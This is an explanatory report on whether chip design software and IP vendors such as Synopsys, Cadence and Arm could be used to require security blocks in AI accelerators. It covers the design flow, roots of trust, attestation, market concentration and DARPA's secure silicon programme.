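# Chip design software and IP vendors as a route for mandating on-chip security blocks

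## How is a chip designed, and what is an on-chip security block?

Engineers use electronic design automation (EDA) software to design, simulate, check and lay out computer chips. Three firms, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA, supply most of it. Synopsys, Cadence and Arm license IP blocks, which are ready-made circuit designs that chip designers include in their own chips. Researchers in AI governance have proposed that advanced AI chips carry security blocks, which are on-chip circuits that identify the chip, check its software, report its state or restrict its use. Nearly every designer of advanced chips depends on these few suppliers, so they look like a possible route for requiring such a block, though whether they are a good one depends on what each contributes to a design.

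### From specification to silicon

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. The company that sells it, such as Nvidia or AMD, normally designs it and pays a foundry, most often TSMC in Taiwan, to manufacture it. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) gives the example of AMD's MI455X, which has 320 billion transistors on 12 logic dies, and divides the work that leads to such a chip into thirteen stages.

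Chip design starts with a specification that sets targets for speed, power, area and cost. The designer then draws a block diagram that divides the chip into units and allocates area to each. This is the natural stage to decide on a security block, because it has to share the chip's limited space and connections with the other units.

Engineers then write the design as register-transfer level (RTL) code, usually in the SystemVerilog language. RTL specifies what each register and piece of logic does on each tick of the chip's clock. Flashbots' *ZTEE*, an essay on chip supply chains from a blockchain research company, gives a one-line example in which an output is off whenever inputs A and B are both on or inputs C and D are both on. An accelerator needs far more code, and its designer does not write all of it. According to Wong and colleagues, only 20–30% of the RTL in most modern systems-on-chip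 is custom, and the rest is reused or licensed blocks. For instance, Arm sells processor cores, and Synopsys sells controllers for memory and for standard connections such as USB. The figure is for chips in general, and the custom share may be higher in a large accelerator.

Before the code becomes gates, the team simulates it with millions of randomly generated inputs. The team also uses software to prove that certain properties always hold, for example that only privileged software can reach a given register. This verification can take up to 70% of the total effort. The team then freezes the RTL, and any later change requires a formal change order and new checks.

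Logic synthesis software translates the frozen RTL into a netlist, a list of logic gates and the connections between them. The gates come from a standard cell library, a catalogue of small pre-designed circuits for one manufacturing process. Flashbots' one-line example could become a single cell, since libraries include that combination. A separate program proves that the netlist and the RTL compute the same function, and engineers repeat this equivalence check after each later transformation.

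Placement and routing turn the netlist into a physical layout. The software positions each cell, builds the network that carries the clock signal and draws the wires, in as many as 19 metal layers for a high-performance AI processor. The layout then has to pass sign-off, the final checks before a foundry accepts it. Sign-off software compares the layout with the foundry's design rules, confirms that its connections match the netlist, and tests whether signals arrive on time and every transistor gets enough voltage. Once the layout passes, the designer sends it to the foundry as a file, commonly in the GDSII format. Engineers call this handover tapeout. The first chips come back in eight to twelve weeks. A mistake found only then is expensive, because one set of masks, the patterned plates the foundry uses to print each layer, costs tens of millions of dollars for an advanced process.

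Wong and colleagues name the leading products at each stage:

| Stage | What exists at the end | Who holds it | Software in common use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Targets and block diagram | Chip designer | In-house models; Synopsys DSO.ai |
| RTL and verification | Code | Chip designer, with some blocks under licence | Synopsys VCS, Cadence Xcelium, Siemens Questa |
| Synthesis | Netlist | Chip designer | Synopsys Design Compiler, Cadence Genus |
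| Placement and routing | Layout | Chip designer or a design partner | Synopsys IC Compiler II, Cadence Innovus |
| Sign-off | Layout that meets the foundry's rules | Chip designer or a design partner | Synopsys IC Validator, Cadence Pegasus, Siemens Calibre |
| Manufacture | Masks, wafers and chips | Foundry | Synopsys Sentaurus, for developing the process itself |

Until tapeout, the design stays with the designer, or with a partner such as Broadcom that does part of the work. The EDA vendor sells a licence, and the designer runs the software on its own servers or on rented cloud capacity. A Synopsys program may therefore process every gate in a chip without anyone at Synopsys knowing what the chip contains. The foundry receives the finished geometry, normally without the RTL, which describes what the circuits do. Much of the case for or against the vendor route depends on whether supplying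 the tools for a chip gives a vendor any control over what is in it.

### Process design kits, soft IP and hard IP

This software is useless without information from the foundry, which supplies it as a process design kit (PDK), a set of files that describe one manufacturing process to the design tools. A PDK includes the outline, pin positions, timing and power use of each standard cell, and electrical models of the transistors. It also contains the design rules on spacing, width and density, which can fill a manual of more than 1,000 pages. Foundries give PDKs to EDA vendors as well as to chip designers because the vendors build the rules into their software so that it can simulate the process accurately (Kleinhans, *The EDA Chokepoint Dilemma?*, 2022).

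Foundries require recipients of these files to sign non-disclosure agreements, and they grant access in tiers. The largest customers, such as Apple, Nvidia and AMD, help to define a process and may see its kit three years or more before production, while ordinary customers accept the finished rules. EDA and IP vendors also get early access, because they need several months to prepare cell libraries and IP blocks for a new process. Flashbots points out that the secrecy extends to any layout derived from a PDK, so a designer cannot publish its layout even if it owns every circuit in it. The best-known exception, a kit that Google and the foundry SkyWater released in 2020, is for a 130-nanometre process more than twenty years old. Anyone outside the industry trying to check that an advanced chip contained a given security block would therefore have no public layout to compare it with.

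The PDK is also why IP blocks come in two forms. Soft IP is RTL code that the licensee synthesises with the rest of its design and lays out in its chosen process. Hard IP is a finished layout for one foundry process. The licensee places it in the floorplan as a closed rectangle and connects it at the edges. Memory arrays and analogue circuits usually come as hard IP because their behaviour depends on exact geometry.

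A security block supplied as soft IP is easy to move between processes, but a licensee that can read the code can in principle change it or leave part of it unconnected (some vendors encrypt their code to make this harder). Hard IP would be much more difficult to alter, but the vendor would have to lay out and qualify the block again for every process in which a customer might want it.

### What a root of trust contains

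The most important security block here is the root of trust, whose keys and code the rest of the chip relies on to prove identity and integrity. Data-centre chips commonly have one already. One example with public documentation is Caliptra, from the open-source hardware group CHIPS Alliance. The group's slide deck *Caliptra* (2025) lists AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia as the founding companies. The project publishes its RTL and its firmware (the low-level software that runs on the block), which makes Caliptra soft IP. SemiAnalysis' *Caliptra* describes it as a self-contained island on the chip with its own processor.

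The block is also small: the designers' specification, CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*, gives an expected area of under one square millimetre. That is roughly 0.1 per cent of the largest die a lithography machine can expose at once, which measures 26 by 33 millimetres.

A presentation at Hot Chips (2023), a chip industry conference, showed the main parts: fuses, read-only memory, a processor, cryptographic circuits, a random number generator and working memory. The fuses are tiny links that the manufacturer can burn once and never restore. In Caliptra, they store the secret that distinguishes each chip from every other, a random seed in scrambled form. At power-on, the hardware unscrambles the seed, derives the chip's identity key from it and immediately wipes the unscrambled seed. The keys sit in a vault that software cannot read.

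The read-only memory contains the boot code, the first instructions that the block executes. Nobody can change this code after manufacture. It checks the signature on the next piece of firmware, then computes and stores a hash of that firmware, a short fingerprint that changes if any bit of the firmware changes. The boot code lets the firmware run only after these steps, and that firmware then does the same checking and hashing for the next piece. Engineers call the stored hashes measurements.

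Dedicated cryptographic circuits do the hashing and signing. Caliptra signs its certificates with two algorithms, one conventional and one meant to withstand quantum computers. The random number generator turns electrical noise into unpredictable bits, which a chip can use to make its own secret key. Many manufacturers instead generate the key outside the chip and write it in. Flashbots objects that whoever generated the key can keep a copy.

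A secret key alone does not prove a chip's identity to an outsider. During manufacture, Caliptra therefore generates a public key to match its secret identity key, and the chip vendor signs a certificate for the public key. The vendor signs it even if another company designed the block. Without a signature that outsiders trust, the block is present on the chip but cannot prove its identity to them.

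### One attestation exchange

Attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity, software or state, which an outsider can verify. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs have offered it since the Hopper generation, mainly so that customers renting a machine can check it before trusting it with confidential data. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that the newer Blackwell GPUs release the encryption keys for a session only after the check succeeds. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the attestation exchange on a Hopper chip, the H100, by intercepting calls inside Nvidia's software.

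1. The verifier, a program acting for the outsider, collects five certificates. The lowest covers the attestation key, with which the GPU signs its reports. The chip's fused identity key vouches for that certificate, and the others lead up to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root, so that a tampered driver cannot substitute a false one.
2. The verifier checks the signatures along the chain and queries an Nvidia server to find out whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
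3. Next comes the challenge, a request for a report together with a nonce, a random number that the verifier uses only once. A reply that carries the right nonce cannot be a recording of an older one. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the nonce among the fields of an attestation result.
4. The GPU replies with 64 records, each holding a hash of some piece of firmware or configuration, and signs the whole report with its attestation key.
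5. The verifier tests that signature against the attestation certificate, downloads Nvidia's reference values for the driver and firmware in question, and compares them with the report. If there is a mismatch, it concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state.

A successful exchange shows that a genuine Nvidia chip is running firmware that Nvidia has approved. It does not reveal where the chip is, who owns it or what it is computing. It also relies on Nvidia to sign the certificates, run the revocation server and publish the reference values.

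### Why some people want these blocks in AI chips

Proposals for on-chip governance would use this machinery, which now reassures customers, to inform regulators or enforce their rules. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes several uses. One is to check a chip's location, because smugglers get round US restrictions on exports of advanced AI chips. If a chip had to sign replies to servers at known locations, the delay of each reply would show the maximum distance between the chip and the server. Another is to verify how much computation developers use to train a model. The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that regulators rely on developers' own figures. A signed count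 from the chips would be independent evidence. The most restrictive use is licensing, in which a chip would stop after a set amount of computation until its owner obtained a new cryptographic licence. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes placing thousands of small licence-checking blocks across each accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat every one.

These ideas are at different stages of development. Attestation is in commercial use, and a location check could reuse the same signed reply with a timer added. On-chip metering still needs research and development, in Ansari's assessment, and the mechanisms a treaty would need most are generally the least mature. There is also a political precedent against these ideas. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper chip, which would have given its agencies access to private calls. O'Gara and colleagues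 write that concerns about privacy and about weaknesses in the technology kept it from wide adoption, and they expect similar scepticism towards anything resembling it.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) recommends developing an open-source security IP block, perhaps by extending Caliptra or OpenTitan, which are both open roots of trust. But only chips whose designers chose to include the block would have it. To get it into every AI chip, a government would have to require Nvidia, AMD, the cloud companies that now design their own accelerators, and every newcomer to add it. All of these firms buy software and circuit designs from the same few suppliers. If those suppliers could build in the security circuits by default, governments might not need to regulate each chip designer separately.

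## How concentrated are chip design software and licensed designs?

Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA sell most of the world's chip design (EDA) software, though their combined share depends on what is counted. TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets Sights on IPO* (2025) gives them 32%, 29% and 13% of the 2024 market respectively, or 74% together. *EDA Market Primer* (Kundojjala, Patel and Wong, 2026) puts their combined share above 85%. Licensed designs are about as concentrated, but Arm is the largest supplier overall, and the leader varies by type of block.

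### Why the estimates differ

Kundojjala and colleagues put 2025 revenue at $8 billion for Synopsys, $5.3 billion for Cadence and $2.2–2.5 billion for Siemens EDA, in an industry of $18 billion. Siemens does not publish its EDA revenue, so any combined figure for the three companies is partly an estimate.

Some of the gap comes from Ansys, a maker of engineering simulation software that Synopsys bought for $35 billion in July 2025. In 2024 Ansys was one of the largest independent vendors outside the three, and its sales now count towards Synopsys's. Only 31% of its business is with semiconductor and other high-technology customers, so the purchase added more to Synopsys's revenue than to its position in chip design. The purchase also accounts for much of Synopsys's recent growth. *Synopsys lifts 3QFY26 sales, raises full-year outlook* (Chang, 2026) reported quarterly revenue of $2.48 billion,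 up 42.4% on the year before, whereas Kundojjala and colleagues expected growth of roughly 7–8% for the fiscal year without Ansys.

Market share estimates also depend on whether they count IP. TrendForce probably counted software alone. It gives Synopsys a share only a tenth higher than Cadence's, although Synopsys's total revenue in fiscal 2024 was about a third higher. Synopsys sells far more IP, and without it the two firms' revenues are nearly equal. Kundojjala and colleagues include the EDA vendors' IP but cannot have included Arm's, because their total leaves only about $2.4 billion for all the other companies in the industry, and Arm alone earns more than that.

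A broader count gives a lower share. The ESD Alliance, part of the industry association SEMI, collects confidential revenue figures from EDA and IP companies. SEMI's *ESD Alliance Reports Electronic System Design Industry Posts $5.5 Billion in Revenue* (2026) covers the last quarter of 2025. Adding SEMI's figures for the other three quarters gives about $21.2 billion for the year. That total includes roughly $2 billion of IP revenue a quarter, which is too much to exclude Arm. The three vendors' revenues, as given by Kundojjala and colleagues, would be about 74% of the total. TrendForce also gives 74%, but the match looks like a coincidence because the two calculations count different things.

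SEMI's total also includes software for designing printed circuit boards, which makes up about 9%, and tools for older kinds of chip, where Chinese vendors have gained some share. Neither matters much for AI accelerators, which need advanced manufacturing processes. Kundojjala and colleagues write that every advanced chip depends on software from the three firms, and that no other vendor has more than 5% of any core category. The higher estimate is therefore more accurate for AI chips, and may even be too low.

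### Shares at each design step

The combined figure hides large differences between steps. These are Kundojjala and colleagues' estimates for the leading products:

| Step | Products and shares |
|---|---|
| Simulation of the RTL | Synopsys VCS 45–50%, Cadence Xcelium 40–45% |
| Emulation (running the design on special hardware before the chip exists) | Cadence Palladium 55–60%, Synopsys ZeBu 35–40% |
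| Synthesis | Synopsys Design Compiler 84–85% |
| Timing checks at sign-off | Synopsys PrimeTime over 90% |
| Layout checks at sign-off | Siemens Calibre over 85% |

Siemens EDA is the smallest of the three by revenue, but its software runs a check that nearly every advanced layout has to pass. The three companies' market shares at advanced processes have barely changed in a decade. The main exception is placement and routing, where Cadence gained 10 to 15 percentage points from Synopsys between 2015 and 2020.

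Kleinhans counts more than 40 steps in the design process and notes that companies regularly mix tools from several vendors. Only the three large firms cover the whole flow for all types of chip, while smaller vendors specialise in a single step or a single type of chip. Synopsys told investors in 2019 that it had a 100% share at 12 nanometres and below, and Cadence said in 2022 that all of the top 20 semiconductor companies used its digital design software. Both claims can be true because a company that synthesises its netlist with one firm's program and simulates it with the other's counts as a customer of both. Synopsys gave a much lower figure for designs that used its flow alone, roughly two-thirds of those on the 3-nanometre process in early 2023.

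If a requirement applied to only one vendor, designers could switch to another for most design steps, though switching is slow and expensive. A government would probably need to cover all three main vendors, Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA. Siemens EDA's operations are largely American, but its parent company is German.

### Why the oligopoly lasts

Kleinhans expected the market to remain an oligopoly, especially for the most advanced chips, and nothing since 2022 contradicts him. His first reason is the cost of research and development, which he put at more than 35% of the vendors' revenue, the highest proportion in the semiconductor industry. Kundojjala and colleagues give lower figures: 34% for Synopsys, 30% for Cadence and an estimated 25–28% for Siemens EDA. Only a firm with large sales can spread such costs, and each new manufacturing process adds to them, with over 25,000 design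 rules at 3 nanometres.

The experience of Mentor Graphics, now Siemens EDA, suggests how hard it would be to build a full suite of chip design software from scratch. Mentor was the largest EDA vendor in the late 1980s, when it decided to rewrite its entire suite. The new version was years late, slow and full of bugs. Mentor lost $61.6 million in one year and laid off 15% of its staff, and Cadence overtook it. A newcomer today would face a more complicated task and wouldn't have the existing customers that Mentor had.

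Switching is also hard for customers. Kleinhans stresses that engineers are reluctant to learn a new program from scratch. Kundojjala and colleagues add that each design step uses the output of the one before, so a company that replaces its synthesis tool has to repeat placement, routing and sign-off. Each year, more than 95% of customers stay with their core tools, and more than 99% stay with their sign-off and analogue tools.

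The contracts reinforce this. Large customers sign multi-year agreements for a bundle of tools, so a team that already has Synopsys's synthesis program at no extra charge has little reason to try Cadence's. Some customers announce a trial of a competitor's product, but they typically abandon it after the existing vendor offers a discount of 15–25%. Most licences now run for a fixed term, and a customer that stops paying loses access to the software.

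The third reason Kleinhans gives for the concentration is that each extra EDA vendor means more joint work for foundries on every new process. According to Kundojjala and colleagues, work on the process design kit (PDK) starts about 24 months before production. Foundries also specify which tools their customers must use for the final checks. TSMC, Samsung and Intel all require a layout to pass Siemens' Calibre, so some of the vendors' power comes from the foundries.

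The large firms also buy many of the companies that might have grown into competitors. By 2022 Synopsys had acquired more than 100 companies, business units or technologies. A start-up with a better tool for one step can profit from being bought, but the number of firms selling a complete design flow stays at three.

Kleinhans made this case to assess export controls. In his account, the perfect chokepoint is an indispensable product from very few suppliers, ideally one, in a market that is hard to enter. The standard example is the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine, which only the Dutch firm ASML makes. EDA has three suppliers rather than one, but he still concluded that the United States and its allies could use it to hold back Chinese chip design in the medium term. He also favoured public support for open-source tools, which he did not expect to weaken the three firms at the cutting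 edge.

His argument is about withholding software, and concentration is enough for that because a designer with no alternative supplier cannot finish an advanced chip. Under a security-block requirement, the vendors would instead have to keep supplying the software and also influence what their customers design with it. High market share lets them threaten a customer who refuses, but it does not help them check whether the customer has complied.

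### Licensed designs

Unlike tool vendors, IP licensors supply blocks that become part of the chip. IP is also the largest segment of the sector. SEMI counted $2.33 billion of IP revenue in the first quarter of 2026, or 41% of the total.

Esteve (2025), in *Design IP Market Increased by All-time-high*, estimates that licensors of chip designs earned $8.5 billion in 2024. Arm had 44% of this and Synopsys 23%. The four largest firms, which also include Cadence and the connection specialist Alphawave, had 75%. In 2016, Arm had 48.1% and Synopsys 13.1%. Global Market Insights, a seller of market reports and a weaker source, estimates that Arm had more than 40% in 2025 and the top five firms had 71%.

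These numbers are less reliable than they look. Esteve founded IPnest, the research firm that produces the ranking, and he says in *SemiWiki Acquires IPnest!* (Nenni, 2026) that many vendors keep their detailed results secret. His customers include the three large EDA firms, so he has good contacts but is also ranking companies that pay him.

Licensors charge a fee when a customer licenses a design and, in many cases, a royalty on each chip sold. By fees alone, Synopsys led Arm in 2024, with 32% of the market to Arm's 30%. Royalties can continue for years after a design is finished, so fees are probably the better guide to which firms supply designs for new chips.

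For AI chips, the type of block a vendor sells matters more than its overall ranking. Arm mostly sells processor designs, and Esteve describes mobile devices as its preferred market. Synopsys, Cadence and Alphawave concentrate on high-performance computing and sell interface blocks, which move data between a chip and its memory, its host computer or other chips. In SemiWiki's *The AI wave drives new changes in the semiconductor IP industry*, Esteve gives Synopsys 77% of licensed USB blocks, 67% of those for PCIe (the usual link between an accelerator and its host) and 58% of controllers for DDR memory. Interface IP was worth $2.5 billion in 2025, ten times as much as in 2009. Synopsys was weak in processors and has since sold that business to the foundry GlobalFoundries, in a deal that closed in June 2026 according to Design & Reuse. Arm's 44% therefore overstates its reach in AI accelerators,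 and Synopsys's 23% probably understates its own.

The public rankings do not give market shares for security blocks, the type of IP that matters most here. TechInsights' *Market Data* (2026) treats security as a separate category of IP, but only in a report for subscribers.

These shares count only what designers buy. A circuit that Nvidia or Google designs for its own chips has no sale price, so the figures omit it, and a 67% share of licensed PCIe blocks could be a much smaller share of the PCIe blocks in AI accelerators. The shares also don't show how readily customers switch suppliers. Customers seem to change IP supplier more readily than they change tools. Kundojjala and colleagues report that when Synopsys had no blocks ready for Intel's new 18A process, the early orders went to Cadence. A licensor that added an unpopular condition to its blocks would also risk losing orders, unless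 its competitors had to add the same condition.

### Ownership ties

A vendor that supplied a mandatory block to competing companies would need the trust of all of them. Several recent deals make that trust harder to gain.

Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips, now owns part of Synopsys. Synopsys (2025) announced on 1 December 2025 that Nvidia had bought $2 billion of its stock at $414.79 a share. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Buys $2 Billion of Chip Software Maker Synopsys Stock* (2025) puts the stake at 2.6% of Synopsys's outstanding shares. The companies signed and closed the deal the same day, according to *Synopsys in $2 Billion Private Placement and Strategic Partnership With NVIDIA* (2025), a note from Synopsys's lawyers, Cleary Gottlieb. The deal came with a multi-year agreement to run Synopsys's software on Nvidia's processors.

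A holding of that size carries few votes. Both chief executives called the partnership non-exclusive, and Synopsys's Sassine Ghazi said his company would work with AMD or Intel in the same way, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Nvidia is likely to matter more to Synopsys as a customer and technical partner than as a shareholder. Synopsys would have commercial reasons to avoid a security block that Nvidia disliked, and AMD or Google might suspect that a block from Synopsys suited Nvidia's designs better than theirs. A regulator would have to plan for these conflicts of interest, though there is no sign so far that Nvidia has used its stake in this way.

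In April 2025 Cadence agreed to buy Arm's Artisan business, which makes standard cell libraries, memory compilers (programs that generate memory blocks of a chosen size) and the circuits that connect a chip to its pins (Cadence, 2025). It completed that purchase in August. In October it completed its purchase of Secure-IC, which it describes as a leading provider of embedded security IP. Cadence can now sell a chip designer the design software, the cells that make up the netlist and a security block to put in it.

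The Artisan deal also shows that a supplier can fill much of a chip without determining what it does. Standard cells may take up most of a chip's logic area, but they are generic gates, and the designer's RTL determines what they do together. Secure-IC's blocks, by contrast, perform specific security functions. Owning Secure-IC also gives Cadence a financial interest in any rule that made such blocks compulsory, so its competitors would look closely at who wrote the specification. An open design such as Caliptra would reduce that concern.

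### Revenue and bargaining power

The suppliers are small next to the companies that use their products. Their 2025 revenue was $21.2 billion, about 2.7% of the whole chip industry's $793 billion by Gartner (2026)'s preliminary count. The proportion has since fallen. EconoTimes' *Electronic System Design Revenue Rises 12.2% as Headcount Falls Year Over Year* reports $5.71 billion for the second quarter of 2026, about 1.4% of the chip sales reported in Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales hit $403 billion in Q2* (2026).

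The ten largest chip designers without their own factories had combined revenue of more than $359.4 billion in 2025, according to TrendForce's *AI Compute Demand Drives 44% YoY Growth* (2026), with Nvidia first and Broadcom second. That is 17 times the revenue of the entire EDA and IP sector, which also sells to memory makers, foundries and cloud companies. The designers' revenue grew by 44% that year, while EDA and IP revenue grew by about 10%.

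Sellers of an essential product usually have more bargaining power when it makes up a small share of their customers' spending. Kundojjala and colleagues estimate that EDA software takes 9–12% of the industry's research spending, and contract prices typically rise by 3–7% a year without driving customers away. Synopsys also depends less on any one buyer than it used to. Intel provided 17.9% of its revenue in fiscal 2017, but no customer provided more than 10% in fiscal 2025, partly because Ansys added to total revenue.

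The customers also have power. Nvidia's share purchase alone equalled a quarter of Synopsys's annual revenue. Cadence says 45% of demand now comes from systems companies, which include the large cloud firms. These companies can afford to support a competitor or develop more of their own circuits. The large cloud firms increasingly ask for custom IP, and Synopsys is changing how it charges for IP in response. ABI Research calls EDA firms and chipmakers technologically codependent, which fits this evidence better than calling the three vendors gatekeepers.

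Customers would have more reason to resist a compulsory security block than a 5% price rise, because the block takes up chip area, needs testing and may worry the chip's buyers, while a price rise leaves the chip unchanged. The vendors have not shown that they could impose a block on their own. They would be in a much stronger position if a legal requirement bound all three.

Mandating security blocks through the vendors would also save a government less work than the market shares suggest, because few companies design advanced AI chips in large numbers. Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta design most of the well-known ones outside China, and unlike the vendors, these companies decide what goes into their chips.

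## Can design software add a security block by default?

Design software could add a security block to a chip automatically, but the designer could remove it. Such software already inserts extra circuits into almost every chip so that factories can test for defects. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded Synopsys and Northrop Grumman to develop tools that would insert a whole security block. In both cases the designer holds the design files and can edit them afterward.

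A vendor could instead write software that won't finish a design without the block, or that produces a signed record of the block's presence. Either approach would be harder to evade than software that simply adds the block, but only if someone outside the design company, most likely the foundry, checked the result before the chip was made.

### How software inserts test circuits

Some of the chips on every wafer are faulty. A test machine finds them by sending signals into each chip and comparing the output with the correct answer. It can only touch the chip's pins, however, and most of the circuits lie far from any pin. Design-for-test software makes them reachable by changing the chip's flip-flops, the small circuits that each store one bit. OpenROAD's *DFT*, part of the manual for an open-source layout program, lists the parts that such a tool adds. The process runs roughly as follows:

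1. An engineer sets the constraints, such as the number of chains to build and the pins they will use.
2. The tool replaces ordinary flip-flops with scan flip-flops, which have an extra input for test data.
3. It links them into scan chains, in which each flip-flop can pass its bit to the next.
4. It connects both ends of each chain to pins and adds a scan-enable signal, which switches the chip between normal operation and test mode.
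5. Another program calculates the test patterns. The test machine shifts a pattern into the chain, lets the chip run briefly, shifts the result out and compares it with the expected one.

Design software can also add built-in self-test circuits, which generate the test patterns and check the results on the chip itself. This helps with memories and other parts that no pin reaches directly. The chip can then repeat the test whenever it powers on.

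Designers accept these additions because without scan chains a company could not reliably separate its good chips from its bad ones, and the effect on area, power and timing is small by comparison. The additions also leave the chip's normal function unchanged, and the designer controls them. A post in *dft scan chain*, a thread on an engineers' forum, explains that the tool skips any flip-flop the designer has marked "dont touch".

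Designers of data-centre chips include a root of trust because customers want to check the machines they rent. They have no similar reason to add a block that reports to a regulator, meters computation or stops the chip when a licence expires, since the chip would work and sell just as well without it.

Security blocks are also harder to insert than scan chains. Scan insertion repeats one substitution across the whole netlist, regardless of what the chip does. A root of trust has to keep the main processors from running until it has checked their firmware, and it needs access to fuses, memory and the reset signal. The tool would have to identify all of these in each new design. It would therefore make more sense to insert the block in the block diagram or the RTL, well before the software adds scan chains.

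Some programs add security logic automatically at these earlier stages. *VeriLeaky* (2025) describes tools for logic locking, which makes a circuit work correctly only when it receives a secret key. Most alter the netlist, but ASSURE alters the RTL. It converts the code into a tree, finds the constants, branch conditions and operations, and makes each depend on bits of the key. *LLMs for Secure Hardware Design and Related Problems* (2026) covers AI agents that lock a design, confirm it still computes the same function, and then attack the lock to test it. Writing software that inserts security logic is probably no longer the main obstacle.

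### DARPA's secure silicon programme

DARPA launched the Automatic Implementation of Secure Silicon programme (AISS) in March 2019 to make a full security block nearly as easy to add as a scan chain. At the time, according to DARPA (2019), a chip took six to nine months to design, and twice as long if the company wanted it to be secure. Large chipmakers employed their own security experts, but smaller companies had no such staff and no strong financial reason to hire them. Serge Leef, who ran the programme after 28 years at Mentor Graphics, said in AFCEA's *Ensuring the Physical Security of Microelectronics* that he wanted chip security to be "as common as fluoride in water".

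DARPA (2020) announced two teams. Synopsys led the first, with Arm, Boeing, the monitoring company UltraSoC, the University of Florida, Texas A&M University and the University of California, San Diego. Northrop Grumman led the second, with IBM, the University of Arkansas and the University of Florida.

Every chip designed with the new tools would have two partitions, one for its application and one for security. The security partition would hold a "security engine", a root of trust with additional functions. Leef (2021), in *NDIA Electronics Division Meeting with Serge Leef*, showed three example engines, built around an Arm processor, Synopsys's ARC processor and the open RISC-V instruction set. All three combined cryptographic circuits and memory with logic locking and a physically unclonable function, a circuit that derives the chip's identity from tiny random variations in manufacturing.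 Two also had watermarking circuits. The security rules an engine enforced could change after the chip was in use.

Synopsys had to build both an engine and the software to place it in a chip, which DARPA called system synthesis. The company planned to supply the root of trust from its own IP catalogue and to centre the work on TestMAX, its design-for-test product (Synopsys, 2020). Boeing contributed an aerospace chip design for trials. Arm took on a reference platform for secure chips, a process for verifying and implementing them, and a system for managing devices through attestation. Arm vice president John Goodenough explained this work in *Arm Research Selected for DARPA Secure Silicon Program*.

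Northrop Grumman worked on its own engine and on an asset management infrastructure. This infrastructure was a cloud system that would store each chip's keys, certificates and watermarks and track the chip throughout its life. The work drew on SHIELD, an earlier DARPA programme that had produced a separate authentication chip, 0.1 millimetres in size, that could travel with a component. The two teams agreed that Synopsys would provide tools and IP and Northrop Grumman would provide the tracking system.

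The programme treated security as a fourth design goal beside power, area and speed. A user would say how much each mattered, and the software would search for the best combination of parts. Leef (2022), in *Managing Security Trade-offs Against Economics of Chip Design*, wrote the quantity to optimise as

S(a × performance, b × size, c × power, d × security)

where a, b, c and d are weights that the user chooses. The security weight splits into four, one for each type of attack that AISS addressed:

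- side channels, through which secrets leak in a chip's power use or emissions
- reverse engineering
- supply-chain fraud, such as cloned or recycled chips
- malicious hardware

In Leef's examples, a network router has a security weight of 8, a guided projectile 7 and a lawn sprinkler 1.

This search needs a quick estimate of how secure each candidate design would be, and there may be billions of candidates. Leef still listed measuring security as a key challenge in 2022, two years into the work. AISS was also far from a mandate, because its users could set the weights to give up security for a smaller or faster chip, whereas a mandate would set a minimum level of security.

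DARPA's headline goal was to cut the time needed to turn an architecture into security-hardened RTL from a year to a week. Even if the teams had fully met it, the software would have produced RTL containing a security engine, and the designer would still have had to handle synthesis, layout and tapeout.

### What the programme delivered

AISS was due to run for four years from 2020. DARPA does not appear to have published a final report or announced whether either team reached the one-week goal. DARPA's official programme page, *AISS*, describes the programme's aims but gives no results.

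The evidence of a result comes from the University of Florida, which had researchers on both teams. *CAD for Trust*, a project page by one of those researchers, reports a proof-of-concept chip design with hardware and firmware for unclonable identities, logic locking and watermarks. This shows the parts can work together in one design, but the page includes no design time and lists no commercial user.

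A later design from the same university shows more clearly what automatic insertion involves. In *Security Enclave Architecture for Heterogeneous Security Primitives for Supply-Chain Attacks* (2025), Raj, Chatterjee and colleagues took their list of threats from AISS and built a configurable block called CITADEL. Its own small processor communicates with the chip's other blocks through wrappers, which are thin layers of logic around each block. Most IP blocks already have a standard wrapper for testing, and CITADEL extends it. At power-on, CITADEL can hold the other blocks in reset while it checks the chip's identity and supplies the keys that unlock them. An automated design flow generates CITADEL along with the rest of the chip.

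CITADEL increased the area of three small test designs by 10.5–17.5% on average. It took up about 0.76 square millimetres on an old 45-nanometre process, which would be negligible on a large AI accelerator. These figures come from synthesis, not from manufactured chips. The automated flow handled only designs with a single clock and reset domain, and large accelerators normally have many. Raj and colleagues leave integrating CITADEL with complex industrial chips to future work.

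It is unclear how much of AISS reached commercial products. Synopsys said in 2020 it looked forward to adding design-for-security features to its IP and tools, and Arm hoped to use the results in its Corstone and CryptoIsland products. Neither company appears to have announced a product that adds a security engine by default. However, Mike Borza, a Synopsys scientist, wrote in *Securing Chipset Design in DARPA's AISS Program* (2020) that the work would help shape the security in the company's products five to fifteen years later, between 2025 and 2035. Some of it may also be in current tools without the AISS name.

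Even a clear success would have had limited relevance to AI chips. Leef aimed the programme mainly at mid-size companies and defence contractors, since the largest chipmakers, such as Intel and Broadcom, had expert teams that built custom security. The companies that design most advanced AI accelerators also have such teams. Automatic insertion would save them some engineering time, but they leave metering and licensing blocks out of their chips for reasons other than a lack of expertise.

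### How a designer could remove the block

AISS was meant to protect designers from other people. Raj and colleagues, for example, consider untrusted foundries, untrusted test facilities and rogue users, and assume that the designer wants the protection. Under a mandate, the designer might be the one trying to defeat the block, and many AISS techniques do not help against that. With logic locking, a foundry cannot sell working copies of a chip because it lacks the key, but the designer has the original, unlocked circuit and could manufacture that instead.

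If a Synopsys tool added the block to the RTL, the resulting code would be stored on the designer's own servers. An engineer could delete the lines that include the block, or replace its outputs with fixed values that always signal approval. The equivalence check would not detect the change, because it compares the netlist with whatever RTL the designer provides.

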